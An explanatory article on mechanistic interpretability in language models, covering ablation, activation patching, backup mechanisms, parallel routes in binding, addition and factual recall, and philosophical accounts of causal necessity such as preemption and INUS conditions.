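# Different internal routes to the same answer in language models, and why removing one feature often leaves the answer unchanged

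## Components, features and ablation in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, including which parts carry which information and how later parts use it. One of its basic methods is to remove a part of a trained network and see whether the network's behaviour changes. In language models, researchers often remove a component that looks essential to an answer, and the model still gives the same answer. The model may have a second way of reaching the answer, other components may make up for the loss, or the removal may have left the relevant information in place. Sometimes the component was less important than it seemed from the first measurement.

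### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a score for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in terms that most later work has adopted. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite it. The layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result:

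stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers added. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, so a component in layer 2 can directly affect a component in layer 9. Because the final vector is a sum, we can ask how much each component contributed to it.

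The attention output comes from several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. At a given position, each head compares a vector computed there (the query) with vectors computed at that position and every earlier one (the keys). This gives a set of weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average information from those positions, then adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions and the choice of what to copy from them are separable, since different matrices in the head govern them.

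An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the size of the stream. The entries in the middle are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Roughly, heads route information, and MLP layers transform it or supply stored facts.

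After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

### Features

Some neurons in a language model stand for a single property. One might be strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it might make the model more or less likely to mention blue things. Many other neurons respond strongly to several unrelated properties, which makes it hard to say what removing one of them would remove. A common explanation is that models represent more properties than they have dimensions, so the properties have to share neurons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established for large models.

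Researchers therefore often work with directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and its dot product with an activation measures how strongly a given property is present. Researchers can find directions without choosing the properties in advance by training a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an activation to a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero ones. Standard training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the list, and the second penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each entry in the list has its own decoder direction and often responds to something a person can recognise.

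A feature is a neuron, a direction, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder that researchers take to represent one property. Barez and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the presence of the concept and be causally relevant to it. Researchers test causal relevance by intervention. A feature that passes this test is not necessarily unique. In Barez and colleagues' example, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request may be only one of several internal representations of refusal.

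### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence about removing parts of a language model comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which an English speaker completes with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. The researchers generated sentences with this pattern from 15 templates, using random names, places and items, and gave them to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

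The main measure of success was the margin, or logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". When the margin is positive, the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3% of them. On a single sentence, a margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49% because the model also gives substantial probability to words other than the two names.

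The margin has two advantages over the probability. First, it splits into a sum of contributions from individual components, because the logits are a linear function of the final stream vector, apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding. Probabilities do not add in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Second, the margin is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, for example by signalling that some name should come next. However, the margin can also grow when the wrong answer's logit falls and the right answer's does not rise, and an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can cause this. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

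Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the logits and proposed the following route. At the second "John", certain heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before. Heads at the last position read that signal and pass it to the queries of the name-mover heads. This lowers the name movers' attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary". They copy "Mary" into the stream at the last position, which raises its logit.

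The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name was among the tokens with the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

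An account like this is called a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them, proposed to explain one behaviour. The full circuit for the indirect-object task has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside the circuit and left the MLP layers intact. The remaining network kept 87% of the original margin.

### Ablation and activation patching

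Ablating a component means overwriting its activation while the model runs with a value meant to carry no relevant information, then measuring the output. The replacement value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation from an unrelated input, and the choice can change the result. Later components run as usual on the altered residual stream.

Ablation is a blunt instrument. The activation of a head in the middle of a sentence about the Colosseum may carry information about the landmark, the language of the text and the kind of statement it is, and ablation can destroy all of it at once. Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, narrows the question by taking the replacement from a second input that differs from the first in one chosen respect. In the indirect-object task the procedure could run like this:

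1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and store the activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the margin of "Mary" over "John" should be negative. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value stored in step 1.
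4. Measure the margin again, then repeat for every component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a fraction:

restored share = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

A component that makes no difference scores 0, and one that completely restores the clean behaviour scores 1. If the clean margin were 3, the corrupted margin −3 and the patched margin 0, the component would score 0.5. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same formula to models that count the letters in a word, using corrupted prompts that change the word, the letter or both. It calculates the score from logits because they give a more stable score than probabilities.

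Patching finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Here both prompts contain the same two names in the same opening clause. A head that only signals that a name should come next will have much the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes little, however much it contributes to the answer.

Values can also be patched the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Patching clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which parts are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching corrupted values into a clean run (noising) shows which parts are necessary for it, at least for that pair of prompts. The two methods can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that activates only when both words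 are present then raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising identifies every part. Denoising one part at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects both words. Restoring the head alone doesn't restore the completion while "Peace" is still corrupted.

### Direct and total effect

Altering a component can change the output along more than one path. An attention head A can affect the logits directly, because what it adds to the residual stream is still there at the end. It can also affect them indirectly, through its effect on a later component B.

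Suppose A adds 2 to the margin and B adds 1, for a margin of 3, and an ablation reduces A's own contribution to zero. If B keeps its earlier activation, the margin falls by 2, to 1. This drop is A's direct effect. If B recomputes its activation, the drop in the margin is A's total effect, which includes any change in B's contribution. If B relied on A's output, its contribution may also fall to zero, making the total effect 3. But B's contribution might instead rise to 2.5, making the total effect only 0.5. A's direct effect is 2 in both cases.

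*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines two effects of altering a component A. The total effect is the change in output from the ordinary run when A is altered and everything after it is recomputed. The direct effect is the change when A is altered and every other component is fixed at its ordinary value. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Measuring the direct effect takes little or no ablation, because passing A's output through the unembedding, with the final rescaling factor held fixed, gives what A adds to each logit. Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next token, since anything computed at earlier positions has to pass through an attention head to reach the last one.

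Wang and colleagues found the name movers with a similar measurement. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its output when the sentence contained three unrelated names instead, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other attention head. MLP layers could still respond, so this measure is slightly looser than McGrath and colleagues' direct effect. Replacing the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the margin. Replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so those two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right name. Zhang and Nanda later patched whole heads one at a time on the same task and let all later components respond. Using the margin as their measure, they found that only one of the three name movers stood out from the other heads.

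The three name movers in GPT-2 small look indispensable when measured by direct effect, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the margin fell by only 5%. They had expected the task to fail, but other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. McGrath and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a model with 7 billion parameters. On factual prompts, the direct effect was larger than the effect of ablation for most prompts and layers. Ablation would be expected to do at least as much damage as the direct effect alone, since it also deprives later layers of something they may need.

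## Several mechanisms that produce the same answer

An answer can survive an ablation if the model has more than one mechanism for producing it. Several mechanisms may act on the same input, each raising the logit of that answer. Different mechanisms may also produce the answer on different inputs.

These two cases can look the same in an average over a dataset. Suppose a model has a margin of 4 on every input, and no other component responds when researchers ablate mechanism A. If A and another mechanism, B, each contribute 2 on every input, ablating A lowers the margin to 2 everywhere, and the model still prefers the right answer. If A contributes all 4 on half of the inputs and B contributes all 4 on the rest, ablating A lowers the margin to 0 on A's half, where the model no longer prefers the right answer, and leaves it at 4 on B's half. The average margin after ablation is 2 in both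 cases.

### Three ways to retrieve an item from a list

Language models often have to keep track of which things in a text belong together, which researchers call binding. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model has to connect "pie" with "Ann". Earlier studies concluded that models do this by position. On this account, the model works out that "pie" is in the second clause, then retrieves the name from that clause. The most convincing of these studies used lists of two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that the positional account fails for longer lists, where two other mechanisms also contribute.

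A language model that reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" can answer the question "What does Tim love?" through several mechanisms. A positional mechanism stores the number 4, because Tim is in the fourth clause, and retrieves the food or drink in that clause. A symbolic mechanism, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lexical, stores "Tim" and retrieves whatever the text pairs with that name. A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to "tea" and retrieves "tea" if the word is in the text.

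The purpose of the reflexive mechanism is clearer for the question "Who loves tea?" than for a question whose answer is "tea", where the model must already have located "tea" to point to it. "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list and heads attend only backwards, so the vector at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, and a search for the name that goes with "tea" finds no match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that an earlier step uses "tea" to obtain a pointer to "Tim", and a later step follows the pointer.

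All three mechanisms give the same answer to an ordinary question, so the output alone can't show which of them the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made them disagree by patching between two prompts:

| Place in the list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
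| Right answer | tea | pie |

They ran the second prompt, copied the residual stream vector at its last token, and inserted it at the same layer in a run on the first prompt. The later layers then had to answer from the first list with retrieval information from the second prompt. Each mechanism predicts a different word:

- Positional: Ann was in place 2 of the second list, and place 2 of the first list contains "jam".
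- Symbolic: the second question was about Ann, and the first list pairs Ann with "ale".
- Reflexive: the pointer is to "pie", which is also in the first list, so the model answers "pie".

If the patch had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

The patched vector has to come from a layer where it contains the retrieval information but not yet the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, this information builds up at the last token in layers 16 to 18. An output of "pie" could also mean that the patch had carried over the finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer appeared nowhere in the first, for example by having Ann love cod. When they patched at the usual layer, the model didn't give that answer, as expected if the patch contained a pointer to something missing from the first prompt. When they patched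 one layer later, the model did give it, which shows that it could name an item outside its list.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two binding tasks on all nine, and the full set of ten tasks on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. In lists of 20 groups, the output followed the positional mechanism almost exclusively when the patch pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the remaining outputs matched none of the three predictions but were close to the position in the patch, so the positional information was still present but imprecise.

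In the middle of the list, the other mechanisms matter more, and how much each contributes depends on the answer's position within its group. With three items per group, the models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first, on the symbolic mechanism when it came last, and on both when it came second.

The researchers then tried to predict the model's output after a patch from a single equation. Let p, s and r be the places in the list that the positional, symbolic and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The score of the item in place i is

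score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_sym[s] · 1(i = s) + w_ref[r] · 1(i = r)

N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ(p) can vary with p. The expression 1(i = s) equals 1 when i is s and 0 otherwise, so the symbolic and reflexive terms each raise the score of exactly one item. To fit the weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, s and r, averaged the resulting probabilities, and trained on 70% of the combinations.

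On Gemma 2 2B, the equation's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The paper's "95% agreement" refers to this similarity, not to how often the equation predicts the right word. A version with only the positional mechanism, which put all the probability on place p, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all 20 items as equally likely.

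Deleting terms from the equation confirmed that the answer's place in its group affects how much each term matters. When the answer came first, deleting the reflexive term lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while deleting the symbolic term lowered it only to 0.94. When the answer came last, deleting the symbolic term lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75, while deleting the reflexive term lowered it only to 0.92.

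These deletions show which terms the equation needs to describe the patched model, but not that the language model would fail without the corresponding mechanism. On an ordinary question, p, s and r are the same place, so all three terms raise the same item's score. Removing one mechanism from the model might therefore leave the answer unchanged, especially at the ends of the list, where the positional mechanism is precise. Losing the other mechanisms would probably be riskier in the middle, where the positional mechanism gives neighbouring items similar scores. The contributions also aren't fully independent, because the symbolic mechanism has more effect when it picks out an item near the one at p and less when that item is near the one at r.

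The mix of mechanisms also changes with the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups and found that the symbolic mechanism lost influence as the filler grew. With 10,000 tokens of filler, there was almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Training a model on images can also change how it binds items in text.

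### Parallel paths in addition and factual recall

Each binding mechanism can in principle supply the whole answer, but in other cases parallel paths supply different parts of it. Anthropic researchers found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model the company released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains their method and applies it to addition, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study a wider range of behaviours.

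The method replaces the model's MLP neurons with features that are easier to interpret. The features come from a separate network that resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. For a given prompt, the researchers keep the attention weights from the original run and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They can then calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the logits. They build an attribution graph with features as nodes and these contributions as connections, then prune the weaker parts and manually group features with similar roles.

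For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains one path for the sum's rough size, one for its final digit, and one of intermediate precision. The rough path leads from features for the approximate size of the two numbers to a feature for sums near 92. The final-digit path starts from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. These activate a "lookup" feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

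The lookup step exists because no single feature can detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds a contribution from each number to a constant and is active if the total is above zero. Suppose a feature were active for both 1+4 and 2+3. The totals for 1+3 and 2+4 use the same four contributions, so together they add up to the same positive amount. At least one of them must then be positive, so the feature would also be active for a sum other than 5.

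Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal values, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the rest of the final-digit path weakened, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size instead weakened the rough path but not the final-digit path. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The answer 98 could mean that the model added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for a number ending in 9 are suppressed, and the model answered 91.

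The final-digit path is therefore essential if only 95 counts as correct. It would look much less important if researchers measured how far the answer was from 95, because 98 and 91 are both close.

Asking the model how it added the numbers doesn't reveal these paths. When Lindsey and colleagues asked, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but their graph for that prompt showed the same parallel features as before.

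The lookup feature is also active in some texts that don't look like addition. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995 from volume number 36. Suppressing the feature there had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction indirectly, through later features. A researcher who measured only direct effects could have dismissed the feature as unimportant.

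A model can also recall a fact through parallel paths. Ameisen and colleagues gave a smaller, 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it assigned "basketball" a 65% probability. One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of several sports. Another starts from the name, raises the logit of "basketball" and lowers that of "football". Ablating the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other path, as we would expect if the paths run in parallel. If one path fed into the other, ablating its features should also have disrupted the path it fed.

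Claude 3.5 Haiku could complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital. It could also have learned to connect Dallas directly with Austin in such sentences. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that both routes are active on this prompt.

The researchers tested the two-step route by suppressing and activating features. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely unchanged but weakened the features that lead the model to name a capital. The researchers also suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

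The swap is good evidence that the model can use its representation of the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much of the preference for "Austin" normally comes from that route. Suppressing the "Dallas" features doesn't show this either, because both routes start there. If the direct route were strong enough, the model could still answer "Austin" after losing "Texas", even though "Texas" had contributed to the original answer. Ameisen and colleagues write of their method as a whole that a mechanism may be important to identify even if it isn't strictly necessary, especially where several work in parallel.

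Attribution graphs have serious limitations. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes. Without error terms, the largest replacement network for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original and to the replacement with error terms, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged much more in subsequent layers.

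The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention weights, which stay fixed in the graph and in Ameisen and colleagues' interventions. If a model would normally compensate for a missing feature by attending to different tokens, these experiments could not detect it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and consider an intervention's effect on the model's actual output the most important check.

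### Mechanisms that take turns

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while most circuit studies look for a single circuit that covers a whole dataset for one task. The standard methods score every connection on every example, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. If the model uses different mechanisms on different examples, averaging combines them.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether researchers would notice. They mixed equal numbers of examples from two tasks, looked for a circuit, and measured its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour:

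faithfulness = (margin of the circuit − margin with everything ablated) / (margin of the full model − margin with everything ablated)

A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and a circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0. The score can be negative if the circuit does worse than that. Using the top 5% of connections in Llama 3.1 8B, Rai and colleagues got these results for addition and entity binding:

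| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task doesn't work on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. It appears to combine the other two. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So a circuit can be highly faithful on a dataset even if it contains two mechanisms that are used on different examples.

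Addition and binding are clearly different tasks, but the same thing could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks: the indirect-object task, entity binding, addition, and the completion of repeated sequences. The variants differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For example, an indirect-object sentence might mention three people instead of two, or use single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it was about as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

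They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. One of the largest drops was in entity binding in Qwen2.5 7B, where the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In that model, the overlap between circuits fell steadily as the positions got further apart. Position in a list also affected the balance of mechanisms in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments, but there the first and last positions behaved alike.

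The 86 one-way results are ambiguous because a circuit may fail on a second variant that uses the whole circuit and something more. For example, one of Rai and colleagues' circuits for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers didn't work for three. An easier problem may need only part of the mechanism for a harder one.

The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are stronger evidence of separate mechanisms. Four were from the indirect-object task and three from entity binding. All the sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions, so changing the surface form of a prompt doesn't always change the mechanism. Overlap in connections is weaker evidence than transfer, because two different circuits can perform the same computation. The median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and both ways (0.54), and was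 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits, an approach they call Data-driven Circuit Discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each example.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total estimated contribution, and record only which connections are in the set.
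3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per example and group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find a circuit for each group with an existing method.

The algorithm isn't given the task or variant each example came from, but it still separated examples from different tasks completely. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences into seven groups, each containing examples from only one task. It also separated the variants well in the seven pairs with no transfer. All the indirect-object examples, and 87% to 99% of the binding examples, fell into groups dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

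The circuits were less cleanly separated than the examples. Different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups' circuits did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The groups are therefore useful suggestions about where a model might switch mechanisms, but each one needs its own test. The results also depend on the initial estimates of each connection's contribution and on how the researchers choose the number of groups.

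### One head with different inputs

Two routes can share a component but give it different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in the indirect-object task. Its method traces a separate circuit for each prompt from one run of the model, so it doesn't average over examples.

The method starts from an attention head that contributes to the answer and traces the head's attention to a particular token back to earlier components. Before the softmax, the attention score for a pair of tokens is xᵀΩy, where x is the vector at the token the head attends from, y is the vector at the token it attends to, and Ω is a matrix made from the head's weights. Franco and colleagues split Ω into pairs of directions, one for each side of the product, and treat anything an earlier component writes along one of these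 directions as a possible signal to the head. They then subtract the signals with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, until the head's calculated attention to the token falls below a threshold. The subtracted signals become the connections in the circuit, and they repeat the process for each earlier head that sent one.

The test sentences put either the indirect object first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", or the subject first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two distinct clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a similarly small model, the circuits formed more clusters, which depended on the wording. So even on the same task, two models can differ in which changes to a prompt lead to a different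 circuit.

In GPT-2 small, both clusters use head 9.9, one of the three main name movers. When the subject comes first, the head relies on a signal that Franco and colleagues automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Four earlier heads write this signal at "Kelly", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly" and copies the name. When the indirect object comes first, it isn't the second item, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

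Ablating head 9.9 would remove a component that both kinds of sentence use. Ablating only the "second item" signal should mainly affect sentences where the subject comes first. If a researcher tested that ablation only on sentences where the indirect object comes first, the signal could look irrelevant to the task.

These circuits explain only part of how the model produces its answers. The method identifies what makes a head attend to a token, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. Another language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. By Franco and colleagues' test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma 2 2B had a description that fitted them better than it fitted random text.

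The same pattern of shared components with different signals appeared across languages. Franco and colleagues gave a multilingual model, mGPT, indirect-object sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, although the model reused many of the same components. Circuits for more closely related languages tended to be more similar, but four languages give only six pairs to compare. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture of overlap and difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

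## What it means for a feature to be necessary

When two routes lead to the same answer, a component on one of them can contribute to the answer without being necessary for it. A component or feature is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. On a single input, researchers can test this by comparing the margin before and after an ablation. The component is necessary for the model's preference for the right answer if

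margin in the ordinary run > 0, and margin after the ablation ≤ 0

Testing whether a feature is necessary is a version of the "but-for" test used in law, which asks whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Halpern (2015) states the test formally in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. In a given model and context, a variable's value is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually occur and the outcome would not have occurred if the variable had some other value. In a neural network, allowing any other value makes the test too easy to pass, because an extreme enough activation in almost any component could change the answer, even if the component normally has nothing to do with it. Ablation studies avoid this by fixing the replacement value in advance.

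A complete claim of necessity therefore specifies the inputs, the replacement value, the output measure, and whether later components may respond to the change.

### Four models with a margin of 4

Suppose a model prefers the right answer by a margin of 4. Component A adds 3, component B adds 3, and everything else subtracts 2. Removing either component leaves a margin of 1, so the model still prefers the right answer, and neither component is necessary on its own. Removing both leaves a margin of −2 and flips the answer, so the pair is necessary.

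Three other invented models have the same margin when intact and the same margin without both components, but they respond differently when only one is missing:

| How A and B work | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: each adds 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Saturated: either is enough to make a later component add 6, and having both adds no more | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
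| Backup: A adds 6 and B adds nothing, but B adds 3 if A is missing | 4 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Joint: A and B add 6 together and nothing alone | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The joint model is the only one in which each component is necessary. In the other three models, the answer stays the same when either A or B is removed on its own, so a researcher who checked only whether the answer changed could not tell them apart. The margin distinguishes them, but only if the researcher ablates each component in turn, because removing A leaves a margin of 1 in both the separate and backup models, and removing B leaves a margin of 4 in both the saturated and backup models.

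Finding no change in the answer is therefore different from finding no change in the margin. When the margin falls from 4 to 1, the odds of the right answer against the wrong one fall from about 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. A model that always gives the more probable of the two answers would still give the same answer. A model that chooses between them at random according to their probabilities would be right 73% of the time instead of 98%. An unchanged margin is a stronger result, but it doesn't show that the component was inactive. In the saturated model, A is active and could produce the full margin without B.

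### What a claim of necessity depends on

A component can be necessary on one input and not on another, even if it contributes the same amount to both. Suppose that on a second question, everything in the separate model other than A and B subtracts 4 from the margin. The intact margin is then 2, and removing A lowers it to −1, which changes the answer. A adds 3 to the margin on both questions but is necessary only for the second answer. For a whole dataset, a researcher also has to say whether "necessary" means that removing the component makes the behaviour fail on every input, on most of them or on average.

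Whether the pair counts as necessary can depend on the replacement value. If A and B each add 3 to the margin on this input but only 2 on average, replacing both with their average activations may remove only 1 from each contribution. The margin would fall from 4 to 2, and the model would still prefer the right answer. Removing both contributions entirely would make it prefer a wrong one.

Whether a feature is necessary depends on the output measure, which defines what counts as failure. In the separate model, A isn't necessary for a positive margin, but it is necessary for keeping at least half the original margin. Neither standard is wrong.

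In the backup model, removing A leaves a margin of 1 if B can respond. If the researcher holds B at its ordinary contribution of zero, removing A takes the margin to −2. A therefore has a total effect of 3 and a direct effect of 6, and is necessary only when B can't respond.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long discussed causes that fail the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a case based on the work of David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the best known of this kind. Two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing the first pull the trigger, holds fire. If the first hadn't fired, the second would have, so the death doesn't depend on the first assassin's action, even though that action clearly caused it. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause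 prevents another from operating. Lewis concluded that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, and that a chain of dependence is also enough. In this case, the death depends on the bullet in flight, since by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet depends on the first assassin.

In overdetermination, two causes are each sufficient for an effect, and both operate. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the example of a man shot by a firing squad, with two bullets passing through his heart at once. Neither bullet is necessary for his death, and neither prevents the other from having its effect.

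The backup model is a case of preemption, and the saturated model is a case of overdetermination. The separate model is harder to classify. A and B overdetermine the model's preference for the right answer, since either is enough to keep the margin positive. But they don't overdetermine the size of the margin, because removing either one changes it by 3.

Mackie proposed that what we ordinarily call a cause is often neither necessary nor sufficient. When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they know that an overturned stove could also have started one. They also know that the short circuit would have done nothing without flammable material nearby. The short circuit was an essential part of a set of conditions that was enough for the fire, and other sets could have been enough too. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of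 an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In his notation, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y,

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions that A needs, and Y for every other way of producing P.

In the separate model, A is an INUS condition of the right answer. A is enough when the rest of the model subtracts 2, and so is B. But Mackie also held that a condition causes an outcome on a particular occasion only if the other sufficient conditions are absent. In the separate model and the firing squad they are present, so neither A nor B counts as a cause of the answer, and neither bullet counts as a cause of the death. Mackie accepted this, since people hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death. His account handles backups better. If Smith and Jones commit a crime that their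 boss would otherwise have sent others to commit, their actions caused it, because nobody sent the others.

Mackie also argued that a cause is relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which it makes a difference. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man has developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but not why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't. Activation patching has a similar limit, since it finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts it compares.

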